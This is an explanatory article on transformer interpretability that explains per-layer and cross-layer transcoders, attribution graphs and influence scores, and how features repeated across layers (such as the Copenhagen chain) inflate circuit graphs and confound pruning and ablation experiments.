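# Repeated features across layers and the problem they pose for circuit analysis in transformers

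## What are per-layer features, and how are circuits traced through them?

An attribution graph is a diagram of how a language model arrived at a particular next word. Its nodes include features, which are units that researchers extract from the model's internal activity and that often match a concept a person can name, such as a city or a rhyme. Its edges are the effects of these features on one another and on the output. The same concept tends to appear many times in one graph. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a small 18-layer research model that was given the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" and answered Denmark. One version of the graph for that answer contained a path of length seven made up entirely of Copenhagen features, each from a different layer. The graph alone doesn't show whether each of these copies is a new step in the computation or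 the same information recorded again.

### The running sum inside a transformer

A transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and holds a vector, a long list of numbers, for each one. The vector starts out as a fixed embedding of the token and then passes through a stack of layers. Every layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes the vector at each token separately. Both parts add their output to the vector that is already there. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write this as follows, with x_pre for the vector that enters a layer and x_mid for the vector between its two halves:

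x_mid = x_pre + (sum of the attention heads' outputs)

next layer's x_pre = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

The vector at any depth is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of every attention and MLP layer up to that point. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Layer 20 can directly use whatever layer 3 added, unless a layer in between cancels it. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The tokens with the highest logits are the most likely continuations.

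It would be convenient if each number in the vector, or each neuron in an MLP, stood for one concept. Mostly they don't, and the usual explanation is superposition, which Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, define as a network's representing more features than it has dimensions. In the standard model of this, each feature has a value f and a direction w, and the activation is the sum

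h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_d w_d

An m-dimensional space has room for only m mutually perpendicular directions. If the number of features, d, is larger than m, some of their directions overlap, and reading out one feature also picks up a little of the features that overlap with it (interference). This is workable because features are sparse, meaning each is zero on most inputs, so two overlapping features are rarely active together. Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case, two sparse features stored in a single number. A readout that uses a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, recovers both almost perfectly as the features become rarer, whereas every purely linear readout loses at least half of each feature's variance.

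### From sparse autoencoders to transcoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to undo this packing. It takes an activation x and rebuilds it from a much longer list z in which only a few entries are nonzero:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Training minimises the squared distance between x and x̂ plus a penalty on the size of z, and the penalty pushes most entries to zero. Each entry of z is one feature. Its row of the encoder matrix W_enc, the encoder vector, determines how strongly the feature activates. Its column of the decoder matrix W_dec, the decoder vector, is what it contributes to the reconstruction. Researchers usually interpret a feature by reading the passages on which it is most active.

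A per-layer transcoder (PLT) uses the same two equations as an SAE but has a different target. Its input x is the input of one MLP, and it is trained to approximate that MLP's output, so the loss includes the squared distance between MLP(x) and the transcoder's output. A transcoder is thus a substitute for a piece of computation, whereas an SAE describes what the stream contains at some point. Researchers train a separate transcoder for each layer, and no term in the loss connects the dictionary of layer 5 with that of layer 6.

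The change of target matters a good deal for circuits. If there is an SAE on either side of an MLP, it is hard to say how much a given feature before the MLP contributes to a given feature after it. The effect passes through many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so its size varies with the input. Dunefsky and colleagues give the example of a feature for Polish surnames. An experiment on one sentence might show that this feature activates some later feature, but it would not show whether English surnames do the same, or whether the later feature sometimes stays inactive when the Polish one is active.

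With transcoders the nonlinearity sits inside the features. Between the decoder vector of a feature in one layer and the encoder vector of a feature in a later layer there is, on the same token, only the residual stream, and the residual stream only adds. The contribution of feature i to feature j is then

(activation of i) × (decoder vector of i · encoder vector of j)

The activation depends on the prompt, but the dot product is a constant that we can compute from the weights without running the model. Dot products can also relate a feature to the vocabulary. For one early feature in GPT2-small, an old open model from OpenAI, Dunefsky and colleagues took the dot product of the encoder vector with every token's embedding, and the highest-scoring tokens included "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski". Transcoder features do not seem harder to understand than SAE features, though the test was small.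 In a blind rating of 50 features of each kind from another model, the same researchers judged 41 transcoder features and 38 SAE features interpretable.

Feature circuits were first built from SAE features. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025; first released in 2024) built causal graphs from these features, which required approximating the effects that ran through MLPs. Transcoder graphs are now the standard form, and *Circuit-Tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) introduced an open library for computing them. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the method to a model that takes images as input, and *DifFRACT* (2026) extends it to image generators.

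### Building the graph

Each graph covers one prompt and one output, usually the model's top-ranked token. Ameisen and colleagues developed the procedure, and *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes it for the open Qwen-3 models, using per-layer transcoders with 163,840 features in each layer.

Circuit tracing begins by replacing every MLP with its transcoder, which gives a replacement model. This model only roughly matches the original, because the transcoders' errors accumulate from layer to layer. Even with the largest dictionary that Ameisen and colleagues trained for their 18-layer model, the replacement model picked the same next token as the original on only about half of the test prompts. That dictionary was a cross-layer transcoder, whose features write to the MLP outputs of their own layer and all later layers.

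For a single prompt, one can correct for this by running the original model, recording the exact difference between each MLP's output and the transcoder's reconstruction at each token, and adding that difference back as a constant. These constants are called error nodes. They have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, and nobody knows what they mean. The resulting model, called a local replacement model, reproduces the original's activations and output exactly, but only on that prompt. Because the added constants guarantee this match, it isn't evidence that the two models compute the answer by the same steps.

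Two nonlinear operations remain, attention and normalisation. For each token, attention computes weights that determine how much to take from each earlier token. Normalisation divides the vector by a measure of its size before it enters a layer. The procedure freezes the attention weights and the normalisation divisors at their values from the original run, so that everything between one feature and the next is addition and multiplication by fixed numbers.

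The nodes of the graph are the token embeddings, the features active at each token, the error nodes and the output logits. An edge from a source feature s to a target t has the weight

edge(s → t) = a_s × w(s → t)

where a_s is the activation of the source and w is the virtual weight, so called because no such weight is stored anywhere in the model. For per-layer transcoders it has three factors: the decoder vector of s, a matrix that carries a change in the stream from the location of s to the location of t, and the encoder vector of t. The matrix sums over every route that a signal can take through residual connections and frozen attention heads. If the two features are on the same token and no attention is involved, what is left is the dot product from before, up to the frozen normalisation. For an error node or an embedding, the node's own vector takes the place of activation times decoder.

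A single backward pass from a target yields all of its incoming edges. Apart from a constant for the biases, these edges sum to the input to the target's activation function, so they completely account for each feature's activity within the frozen model. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* reports that computing a graph limited to the 7,500 most influential features takes from a few seconds for the smallest Qwen-3 model to a minute or two for the 14-billion-parameter one.

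A raw graph is too large to read, because around a hundred features are active on each token and even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Pruning ranks the nodes by their total influence on the output (defined below), keeps the top ones that together account for about 80% of it, and then keeps the edges that carry about 98% of what remains. Ameisen and colleagues found that this leaves roughly a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges. They admit that the thresholds are arbitrary. On a prompt that asks for the acronym of an invented organisation, a node threshold of 95% left 236 nodes, while the default of 80% left 55. Analysts then usually sort the remaining nodes by hand into supernodes, which are groups that play the same role on the prompt.

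When attention is frozen, the graph shows what information moved from one token to another but not why the model moved it. Ameisen and colleagues give the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which the model continues with "Sally". The graph correctly links the earlier "Sally" to the output, but it leaves out the interesting part, which is how the second "Aunt" led the model to attend to the word after the first. Similarly, for multiple-choice questions, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the prompt but omits how the model determined that B was correct. The researchers found many such cases and call their graphs for them "essentially useless". Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features and circuits, now offers graphs that also break attention layers into features and trace how attention patterns form, but most graphs in the literature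 on repeated features have frozen attention.

### Influence, replacement and completeness

Pruning and evaluation both need a number for how much one node affects another along all paths, direct and indirect. To get it, take the absolute value of every edge and divide by the total of all edges into the same target, so that each node's inputs sum to one. Write the results into a matrix A with a row for each target and a column for each source. The entries of A are the shares of direct influence. The entries of A² are the shares that arrive by paths of two steps, those of A³ by paths of three, and so on. The influence matrix is the sum of all of them:

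B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. A node's influence on the output is its entry in the logit's row of B.

This example uses a graph with five nodes: e, the embedding of the token "Copenhagen"; c1, a Copenhagen feature in layer 1; r, the error node of layer 1; c2, another Copenhagen feature, in layer 2; and t, the logit for "Denmark". The numbers are invented. To keep the sums short, there are no biases and e has an edge only to c1. The activation of c1 is 5 and that of c2 is 3.

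| Target | Incoming edges | Shares (row of A) |
|---|---|---|
| c1 | e: 5 | e: 1 |
| c2 | c1: 5 × 0.8 = 4; r: −1 | c1: 0.8; r: 0.2 |
| t | c2: 3 × 1 = 3; c1: 5 × 0.36 = 1.8; r: 1.2 | c2: 0.5; c1: 0.3; r: 0.2 |

The edges into c2 add up to 3, its activation, as they should. Now for the influence on t. Feature c2 has only its direct edge, 0.5. Feature c1 has a direct share of 0.3 and another 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 by way of c2, which makes 0.7. All of the input to c1 comes from e, so e also has 0.7. The error node has 0.2 directly and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 through c2, in total 0.3. The same reckoning for the other targets fills in B (the rows for e and r and the column for t contain only zeros):

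| Target | e | r | c1 | c2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| c2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 |
| t | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

Every path traced backwards from the logit ends at an embedding or an error node, so the entries for e and r in the last row sum to one. The replacement score is the share that ends at embeddings, here 0.7. This means that 70% of the influence on "Denmark" leads back to the prompt through features alone, and 30% comes from what the transcoders failed to capture.

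The completeness score looks at one node at a time. For each node with inputs, take the share of its input that comes from anything other than error nodes: 1 for c1, 0.8 for c2 and 0.8 for t. Then average these shares, weighting each node by its influence on the logit and the logit itself by one, as Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, spell out:

(0.7 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.8) / (0.7 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.9 / 2.2 ≈ 0.86

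The gap between the completeness and replacement scores is wider on real models. Zhuo and colleagues compared four cross-layer transcoders on Qwen3-8B-Base. The best one averaged 0.902 for completeness and 0.617 for replacement over 100 prompts. That replacement score means nearly two fifths of the influence on the answer began at error nodes.

Completeness gives partial credit, while replacement counts only paths that are free of error from end to end, so replacement depends on path length. In a simple chain where every node takes 10% of its input from an error node, completeness is 0.9 at any length. Replacement is 0.9² = 0.81 for one feature followed by the logit, and 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48 for six features followed by the logit. Ameisen and colleagues publish a pair of graphs that fits this pattern, for the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via" and the answer "telephone". Completeness was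 similar, at 0.78 for per-layer transcoders and 0.80 for a cross-layer transcoder, but their replacement scores were 0.37 and 0.61. Other differences between the two dictionaries may contribute to that gap. Still, a run of copies lowers the replacement score just by lengthening the path, even when the transcoder in each layer is as accurate as before.

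## Why does the same feature appear in layer after layer?

A run of Copenhagen features across layers can arise in several ways, and only some of them involve the model doing anything more than once. In the carried case, an early layer writes a direction into the residual stream and no later layer removes it, so the dictionary for every later layer contains it again. In the amplified case, later MLPs read the direction and write more of it. In the joint case, several layers each write part of the direction independently. In the transformed case, a later layer reads the direction and produces something different on the same tokens, and the new feature looks like a copy to anyone who judges features by the text that activates them most.

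### One direction through four layers

Let v be a unit vector that represents Copenhagen. For each of four layers, the cells below show how much the MLP writes along v on a token that names the city, with the running total in brackets. The numbers are invented.

| Case | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carried | 1.0 (1.0) | 0 (1.0) | 0 (1.0) | 0 (1.0) |
| Amplified | 1.0 (1.0) | 0.5 (1.5) | 0.75 (2.25) | 0 (2.25) |
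| Joint | 0.5 (0.5) | 0.5 (1.0) | 0.5 (1.5) | 0.5 (2.0) |
| Transformed | 1.0 (1.0) | 0 (1.0) | 0 (1.0), and 1.0 along a new direction w | 0 (1.0) |

In the carried case, layer 1 does all the work, and its 1.0 is still there at layer 4.

In the amplified case, layers 2 and 3 each add half of the value they receive. Layer 3 writes more than layer 2 because it also acts on what layer 2 added. If layer 2 wrote nothing, layer 3 would add only 0.5 and the total would be 1.5. Ameisen and colleagues use the word amplification for similar features that activate each other in sequence, as in the path of seven Copenhagen features. An amplifying chain can involve more than one concept. In the same graph, Copenhagen features also activate a Denmark feature, after which Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other.

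One plausible reason for layers to amplify an existing signal is normalisation. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, measured the length of the residual vector in Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, and found that it grows rapidly with depth. If a signal stays at 1.0 while the whole vector doubles in length, it counts for half as much after normalisation. Amplification would offset this, which would be useful to the model, but that isn't evidence that this is why it happens.

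In the joint case, each layer computes its 0.5 from earlier inputs, independently of what the other layers have written. If we remove one layer, the other three still write 0.5 each. No layer contains the complete computation, and a later feature that requires a total of at least 1.2 along v becomes active only after layer 3.

In the transformed case, layer 3 reads v and writes to w, which might stand for "the answer is a country", and leaves the amount of v unchanged. Ameisen and colleagues distinguish input features, which respond to particular tokens and are common in early layers, from output features, which promote particular next tokens and are common in late layers. An input feature and an output feature can be active on the same token, and their top examples may look much alike, because top examples show where a feature is active, not what it does there.

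A subtler kind of transformation makes a feature narrower. Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, found a layer-2 feature in GPT2-small that is active on the word "evidence" in court cases, economics and science. A related feature in layer 4 is specific to court evidence, so the two would look like copies on a legal text.

### Computation spread over several layers

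The joint case is the least familiar of the four. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) proposed it under the name cross-layer superposition in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, a preliminary research note from Anthropic. Ordinary superposition spreads a feature over many neurons in one layer, and they suggest that a feature can also be spread over neurons in different layers.

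To see why, leave out attention and write F₁ and F₂ for two successive MLPs. A vector x then becomes

x + F₁(x) + F₂(x + F₁(x))

The second MLP receives the first one's output as part of its input. But suppose that, for some feature, this extra part makes little difference to what F₂ does. The result is then close to

x + F₁(x) + F₂(x)

which is what a single, wider MLP containing the neurons of both would produce. The two layers are in sequence on paper and nearly in parallel in practice. Lindsey and colleagues think this quite natural when a model has more layers than the computation has steps. If recognising a city takes one step and there are dozens of layers available, training has no obvious reason to confine the work to one of them.

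The idea that several layers compute a feature jointly is still a hypothesis. Lindsey and colleagues trained a single dictionary on all layers of an 18-layer model and saw many features gradually strengthen over several layers. Joint computation would produce this pattern, but they point out that so would amplification, where one layer produces the feature outright and the next makes it stronger. In the table, the totals 1.0, 1.5, 2.25 and the totals 0.5, 1.0, 1.5, 2.0 both rise step by step, so someone who sees only the totals can't tell which sequence came from layers that build on each other.

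### What an SAE records and what a transcoder records

The number of copies depends on both the model and what the dictionary has to reconstruct. An SAE on the residual stream has to reconstruct everything in the stream at its layer, whichever layer wrote it. If one layer writes a feature and the stream carries it through four layers, the SAEs at those layers will therefore each have a feature for it. Lindsey and colleagues describe a small hypothetical circuit in which two features combine to form a third and all three then persist. Separate SAEs would need 13 features for this circuit, one for each feature at each layer where it is present, and most of the arrows in the resulting graph would mean only that a feature causes itself one layer later.

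The amplified and joint cases also give four SAE features each. The transformed case can too, though this is less obvious. From layer 3 onwards, v and w are active on exactly the same tokens, each with strength 1.0. An SAE could represent them with two features, for a total activation of 2, or with one feature that points along v + w. If v and w are perpendicular, their sum has length √2, so the single feature's activation is about 1.41, and the usual penalty on total activation favours it. Its cosine similarity with v (1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones) is 1/√2, or about 0.71. The result is again one feature per layer, all active on the same tokens, with a direction that seems to have drifted a little.

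Features do drift in this way. In the dictionary that Lindsey and colleagues trained across layers, most features kept a much steadier direction than chance would predict, but their directions still changed substantially, even through layers where the features remained strong. They also compared the residual stream just before an MLP with the MLP's output, and found many features in both, often in rather different directions. They conclude that MLPs seem to relay many features unmodified but in a new direction. Such a feature is neither simply carried nor transformed, since the layer does write to the stream but the information stays the same.

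A per-layer transcoder reconstructs only what one MLP adds. In the carried case, the MLPs of layers 2, 3 and 4 add nothing along v, so a Copenhagen feature wouldn't improve their transcoders' reconstructions. With transcoders, the counts become one feature for carried, three for amplified, four for joint and two for transformed. The seven Copenhagen features in the per-layer graph are more interesting than seven SAE features would be, because simple persistence shouldn't produce them. Each one suggests that an MLP added something when the model processed "Copenhagen".

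An active transcoder feature only suggests that the MLP in that layer writes the feature again, because a transcoder is an approximation whose training rewards having few features active. A single Copenhagen feature in layer 9 may stand in for several small, unrelated MLP effects that happen to coincide on this token, in which case the copy would be an artefact of training. A transcoder feature also has separate encoder and decoder vectors, so two features can both be active on "Copenhagen" while one writes more of the direction v and the other writes something about Denmark. Even a genuine write may therefore transform the information rather than repeat it. If an attention head strengthens v, no MLP transcoder has a feature for that change.

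### How often do features repeat?

Balcells and colleagues measured repetition in GPT2-small, a 12-layer model, using published residual-stream SAEs with 24,576 features per layer. They ran 10 million tokens of the Pile, a large public text collection, through the model and computed the Pearson correlation between each feature's activations and those of every feature in the next layer. They classed a feature as passed through if its correlation with at least one next-layer feature was 0.95 or higher, and as disappeared otherwise. They classed a feature as newly appeared if it had no counterpart in the previous layer.

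By this rule, more than half of the features appear or disappear at each layer, rising to 80% in the later layers. A feature for panic, by contrast, persists from layer 0 to layer 5, with correlations of 0.97 to 0.99 from each layer to the next. GPT-3.5, which wrote the labels, describes it sometimes as "instances of the word 'panic'" and sometimes as words related to a sense of urgency or crisis, so labels are a poor guide to whether two features match.

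An experimenter set the 0.95 cut-off by looking at random pairs of features with similar correlations, judging from their labels whether they meant the same thing, and adjusting the threshold until it settled. A lower threshold would give more repetition. The rule also compares only neighbours, so small changes can add up along a chain. A correlation is the cosine of the angle between two lists of activations, and in the worst case the angles add. The correlations across the five steps of the panic chain guarantee a correlation of only about 0.64 between its two ends, although the actual value may be much higher.

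A feature without a match in the next layer may also still be there, because two SAEs trained separately can divide the same activity differently. Lindsey and colleagues name this randomness as a practical obstacle to matching features after training. Balcells and colleagues checked whether the next layer's SAE had failed to capture the missing features. They looked for each one in the part of that layer's activity that the SAE left unreconstructed and found no sign of it. They suggest that such features split or merge with others. Some of the features that first appear in a later layer do look like combinations of earlier ones. For example, one layer-2 feature for Estonia was almost never active unless two particular layer-1 features, one of them for the Baltic region, were also active.

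Correlation also ignores scale, which is a bigger limitation for explaining why features repeat. If a feature's strength in layer 3 is always 2.25 times its strength in layer 1, the correlation is exactly 1, the same as for an unchanged feature. Carried, amplified and joint features therefore all count as passed through. Balcells and colleagues treat the repeated features mainly as carried ones, which take up dictionary entries without adding information. That is probably right for many of them, but the measurement doesn't establish it. When they switched off individual features, the average change in the next layer was larger for more similar pairs, but the relationship was weak. The rates also don't apply to transcoders, which don't need to repeat a feature that is merely carried.

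Experiments on what MLPs write, however, suggest that much more than copying happens between layers. In *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026) studied the step from layer 7 to layer 8 in Pythia-160M, a small open research model. They trained separate SAEs on the stream after layer 7, the output of layer 8's MLP, and the stream after layer 8. They then searched for triples in which a feature from the earlier stream and an MLP feature together predict a target feature in the later stream. To test a triple, they removed the MLP feature's contribution and measured how much the target feature changed. They counted a change of at least two of the target's standard deviations as strong.

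Of 262,735 candidate triples, 38,125 had a strong effect. In most of these, the target feature's direction was not close to that of either supposed source, the existing feature or the MLP feature. The target's decoder vector had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with both sources in 88.0% of the strong triples, and below 0.4 with both in 62.1%. Straightforward writes also exist. Among triples where the MLP feature and the target had a similarity of 0.7 or more, 70% had a strong effect.

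The experiment shows that direction alone misses many of the causal links between neighbouring layers, which matters for any method that merges features because they point the same way. But the 88% is not the share of features that are transformed. The search considers only features that the MLP changes, which excludes carried ones, and its score favours pairs whose joint effect exceeds the sum of their separate effects. One target can also appear in many triples, along with existing features that are only active at the same time by coincidence. The result is weaker in Gemma-3-4B, an open model from Google, where Droste and colleagues tested only the 30,000 top-ranked candidates and the share with both similarities below 0.7 was 53.6%.

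### What do the later layers add?

Csordás and colleagues studied the model directly, without using a feature dictionary. For each layer of Llama 3.1 70B, they computed the cosine similarity between the layer's output and the residual stream it is added to. Roughly, a positive value means that the layer strengthens what is already in the stream, a negative value means that it erases some of it, and a value near zero means that it adds something new. The earliest layers mostly strengthen what is there, while the rest of the first half tends to erase it. From around the middle of the network onward, the layers mostly strengthen it again. Their outputs also become much smaller relative to the stream, except in the last few layers.

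Balcells and colleagues found the fewest matching features in late layers, although one would expect many there if late layers mainly strengthen existing directions. The two results come from very different models, and a 12-layer model may have no layers to spare for refinement. The measures also differ in what they can detect. As Csordás and colleagues acknowledge, a layer that both strengthens an old feature and adds a new one shows up only as strengthening. Overlapping feature directions make the measure even harder to interpret. The average can therefore be positive even when many features change between layers.

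To study what extra depth is for, Csordás and colleagues trained linear maps from every layer of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model to every layer of the 14-billion-parameter version. The best matches were between layers at the same relative depth. They infer that the larger model spreads the same kind of computation over more layers, in smaller steps. If so, lineages of similar features should be longer in deeper models, because each step would produce its own feature. However, the experiment didn't look at features, and even where the linear fit is good, the larger model could be doing new computation in the part the map fails to predict.

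Later work supports the general pattern. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) reports under-used depth in Qwen 2.5 models of up to 32 billion parameters, including versions trained to follow instructions and to reason at length. In *From Words to Amino Acids*, Siji, Mamaghan and colleagues (2026) found something similar in seven families of protein models, which predict amino acids instead of words. Skipping many of the late layers had little effect on subsequent computation, and in most families this was clearer in larger models. ESM3 was a partial exception because its weakest layers were mostly the earliest. Several of these models fill in masked positions or generate by diffusion, so the pattern isn't limited to models that predict the next token.

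None of this separates amplified from joint features, since both strengthen a direction that is already present. Csordás and colleagues ran a more informative experiment on Llama, in which they skipped one layer at a time on ten maths word problems and measured how much the writes of each later layer changed. Later writes changed considerably when the skipped layer was in the first half of the model, but little when it was in the second half. When they skipped a second-half layer only on earlier tokens, the effect on later tokens was minimal, apart from a few layers at the very top.

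In the amplified case from the table, removing layer 2 cuts layer 3's write by a third, from 0.75 to 0.5, while in the joint case layer 3's write stays the same. The second half of Llama looks more like the joint case, with many layers adjusting the same prediction independently. But the amplified case's gain of one half was arbitrary. If each layer added 5% of the current value, skipping one would lower the next layer's write by just under 5%, and a long chain of such layers would be hard to distinguish from independent ones. The measurement also averages over everything a layer does, so a few strong amplification chains could easily go undetected.

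Csordás and colleagues found, however, that skipping one of these late layers affects the prediction for the current token about as much as skipping an early one. A feature that repeats what earlier layers have written can still help determine the answer.

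## How do repeated features inflate an attribution graph?

Each copy of a feature that helps determine the answer needs its own node in the attribution graph, an edge from every earlier node that affects it, and an edge to every later node it affects. Most of the added size comes from these edges.

### Counting nodes, edges and paths

Suppose that six layers each contain a copy of one feature. Each copy reads the input token and every earlier copy, and each writes to the same target, such as the logit for the answer. Not counting the input and the target, the graph has 6 nodes. It has 27 edges: 6 from the input, 15 between pairs of copies and 6 to the target. A single feature doing the same job would have 1 node and 2 edges.

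For k copies, the number of edges is

2k + k(k − 1)/2

The second term grows with the square of k, so twelve copies have 90 edges, more than three times as many as six. The number of paths from the input to the target grows even faster. A path can go through any one or more of the copies in layer order, so there are 2ᵏ − 1 paths, or 63 for six copies.

The inflation is worse when lineages interact. Suppose m lineages each have a copy in the same k layers, and every copy reads the input and every copy in earlier layers, and writes to the target. The graph has mk feature nodes, 2mk + m²k(k − 1)/2 edges and (m + 1)ᵏ − 1 paths from the input to the target through those nodes.

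| Lineages | Copies in each | Nodes | Edges | Paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 27 | 63 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 12 | 84 | 728 |
| 3 | 6 | 18 | 171 | 4,095 |

These are worst cases, because many edges in a real graph are close to zero and pruning removes them. But the residual stream carries each copy's output to all later layers, and copies respond to the same thing by definition, so many of them probably affect one another.

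Extra nodes also take time to compute and interpret. Building a graph requires one backward pass for each target, so computing time rises in proportion to the number of active features. Interpreting the features can take much longer. In *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models*, finding the texts and images that activate one graph's roughly 1,000 features took 20 hours on an Nvidia H100.

### What copies do to a trace

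How much longer the paths become depends on how the copies are connected. If each of the six copies receives input only from the one before it, the only path has seven edges. Suppose instead that each copy is influenced equally by the input and every earlier copy, and that the target is influenced equally by all six copies. The longest path still has seven edges, but the average length, weighted by influence, is only about 2.9, compared with 2 for a single feature. A long run of copies therefore doesn't mean that most of the influence travels through the whole run.

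In this equal-share example, influence on the target is also spread over the copies. The first copy has an influence of 0.58, the second 0.39 and the last 0.17, whereas a single feature would have 1. Pruning ranks nodes by influence, so it may drop the later copies even though the lineage as a whole accounts for all of the effect on the target.

The problem is different in a strict chain, where each copy reads only the previous one. Every copy then has the full influence of the chain, and the copies can push other features out of the graph. This happens because the 80% cut-off applies to the summed influence of all nodes, which counts the chain's influence once per copy. Suppose a chain of six copies carries 70% of the influence on the logit and one unrelated feature carries the other 30%. Counting only features, the sum is 6 × 0.7 + 0.3 = 4.5, so the unrelated feature accounts for about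 7% of it. If the chain were a single feature, the unrelated one would account for 30%.

A missing copy can also end the trace, which Ameisen and colleagues call chain-breaking. If one layer's transcoder has failed to learn the copy, that MLP's contribution goes into the error node, where the trace stops. In a strict chain, this cuts off everything earlier. Smaller losses also compound. At the earlier example's 10% loss per step, 48% of the influence is left after seven steps. Less influence is lost when other paths bypass the missing copy. In the equal-share example, losing the third copy would cut off 29% of the influence.

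Pruning can break a trace in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues count pruned nodes as errors when they score a pruned graph. For the acronym prompt whose graph shrank from 236 nodes to 55, completeness fell from 0.87 to 0.70. At a threshold of 70%, 27 nodes remained and completeness was 0.58.

Copies also make experiments harder to interpret. The later feature from the previous section activates only if the total along the Copenhagen direction is at least 1.2. In the amplified case, switching off the first copy would deactivate this feature, because nothing would be left to amplify. But switching off the copy in layer 2 would leave a total of 1.5, as would switching off any one copy in the joint case. The later feature would stay active, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the switched-off copy doesn't contribute to it.

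Researchers therefore often intervene on many features at once. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* studied sentences in which the model must choose "a" or "an" before it writes a word such as "accountant". For each sentence, a program collected every feature that was active on the last token and either promoted the planned word or had that word in five of its top ten examples. The experimenters then set all of these features to zero, or to five times their usual value.

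The number of features in a group matters in such experiments. For another acronym, DAG, Ameisen and colleagues reversed the sign of a group that promotes A as the second letter, which had only a minor effect on the answer. They had to set the group to minus five times its original value to see a clear effect. They explain this partly by the fact that the group contained a single feature, while the corresponding group for the first letter, D, had six. These are cross-layer features, so the six are not necessarily copies in the sense used here, but the same difficulty arises whenever several features share a role.

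### The path of seven Copenhagen features

The best evidence on path length comes from a March 2025 comparison by Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic. They trained 10 million cross-layer features and 10 million per-layer features on the same 18-layer model, then built graphs for short passages from the Pile, excluding books. They evaluated graphs on only 260 prompts because of the cost, and did not prune the graphs before measuring path length.

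Ameisen and colleagues measured path length by summing the powers of the matrix A up to a given number of edges. They divided the influence that reaches the logit from embeddings within that length by the influence that reaches it over paths of any length, which gives the share carried by the shorter paths. This share was much larger in the cross-layer graphs, and they consider this one of the most important advantages of cross-layer transcoders.

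They also report the average path length in two graphs of one prompt, a capital-city analogy that is evidently the Copenhagen one. It was 2.3 with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. These figures are for that prompt only, not means over the 260 prompts.

The two dictionaries in the comparison have equal numbers of features, but the cross-layer one is larger because each of its features has a separate decoder vector for every layer it writes to. In an 18-layer model, it has about nine times as many decoder parameters, which may account for part of its advantage. However, Ameisen and colleagues report that, with equal training compute, cross-layer transcoders perform better on some metrics and about equally well on others.

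On the other hand, the measure probably understates how long per-layer paths are, because it includes only influence that can be traced back to an embedding, and long paths lose more of their influence to error nodes. Suppose half of the influence takes a path of two edges and half takes a path of seven, for an average of 4.5. If each step loses 10% to an error node, the average over the remaining influence is about 3.9. Per-layer graphs lose more to error nodes than cross-layer graphs do, so this effect should lower the average path length more for per-layer graphs.

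In the per-layer graph for "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the extra steps come from a path of seven Copenhagen features, which collapsed into Copenhagen features in layer 1 of the cross-layer graph. The model may amplify the signal so often because of normalisation, since the researchers found that the residual vector gets longer with depth in this model too.

The per-layer graph also contained the loop in which Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other. Information in a transformer only moves forward through the layers, so a Copenhagen feature activates a Denmark feature in a later layer, which then activates a different Copenhagen feature in a still later layer.

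Ameisen and colleagues state that this dynamic is invisible in the cross-layer graph. This is because the activation of a layer-1 Copenhagen feature is settled before any later Denmark feature becomes active, so no edge can run from Denmark back to it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a Denmark feature in layer 5 causes the model to write another 0.5 along the Copenhagen direction in layer 7. The layer-1 feature can write that 0.5 into layer 7 directly. The reconstruction is just as good, but the graph now attributes the 0.5 to Copenhagen alone, even though it depended on Denmark.

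The two graphs would then predict different results if a researcher suppressed the Denmark feature in layer 5. The extra 0.5 should disappear according to the per-layer graph but remain according to the cross-layer graph. Ameisen and colleagues call the cross-layer transcoder unfaithful here only to the extent that the loop also exists in the original model. The per-layer graph is also an approximation, so it can't establish by itself that the loop is real.

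### Node counts from other groups

The simplest measure of the inflation would be a direct count of nodes, but such counts are hard to find. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) present an open library for training cross-layer transcoders in *CLT-Forge*. They write that attribution graphs can quickly grow to hundreds of nodes, partly because similar features emerge in several layers, and that cross-layer transcoders make the graphs much more compact. They cite earlier work for the claim about compactness, and they evaluate their library on correctness and scalability, not on the size of its graphs compared with per-layer ones.

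That work is a joint replication that Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues published on Neuronpedia in August 2025, with contributors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations. They trained both kinds of transcoder on GPT-2, giving the per-layer ones four times as many features to roughly match the parameter counts. They then plotted the replacement score against L0, the average number of features active per token, for unpruned graphs on 260 curated prompts. Cross-layer transcoders generally scored higher at the same L0, but the researchers describe per-layer transcoders as "not dramatically worse".

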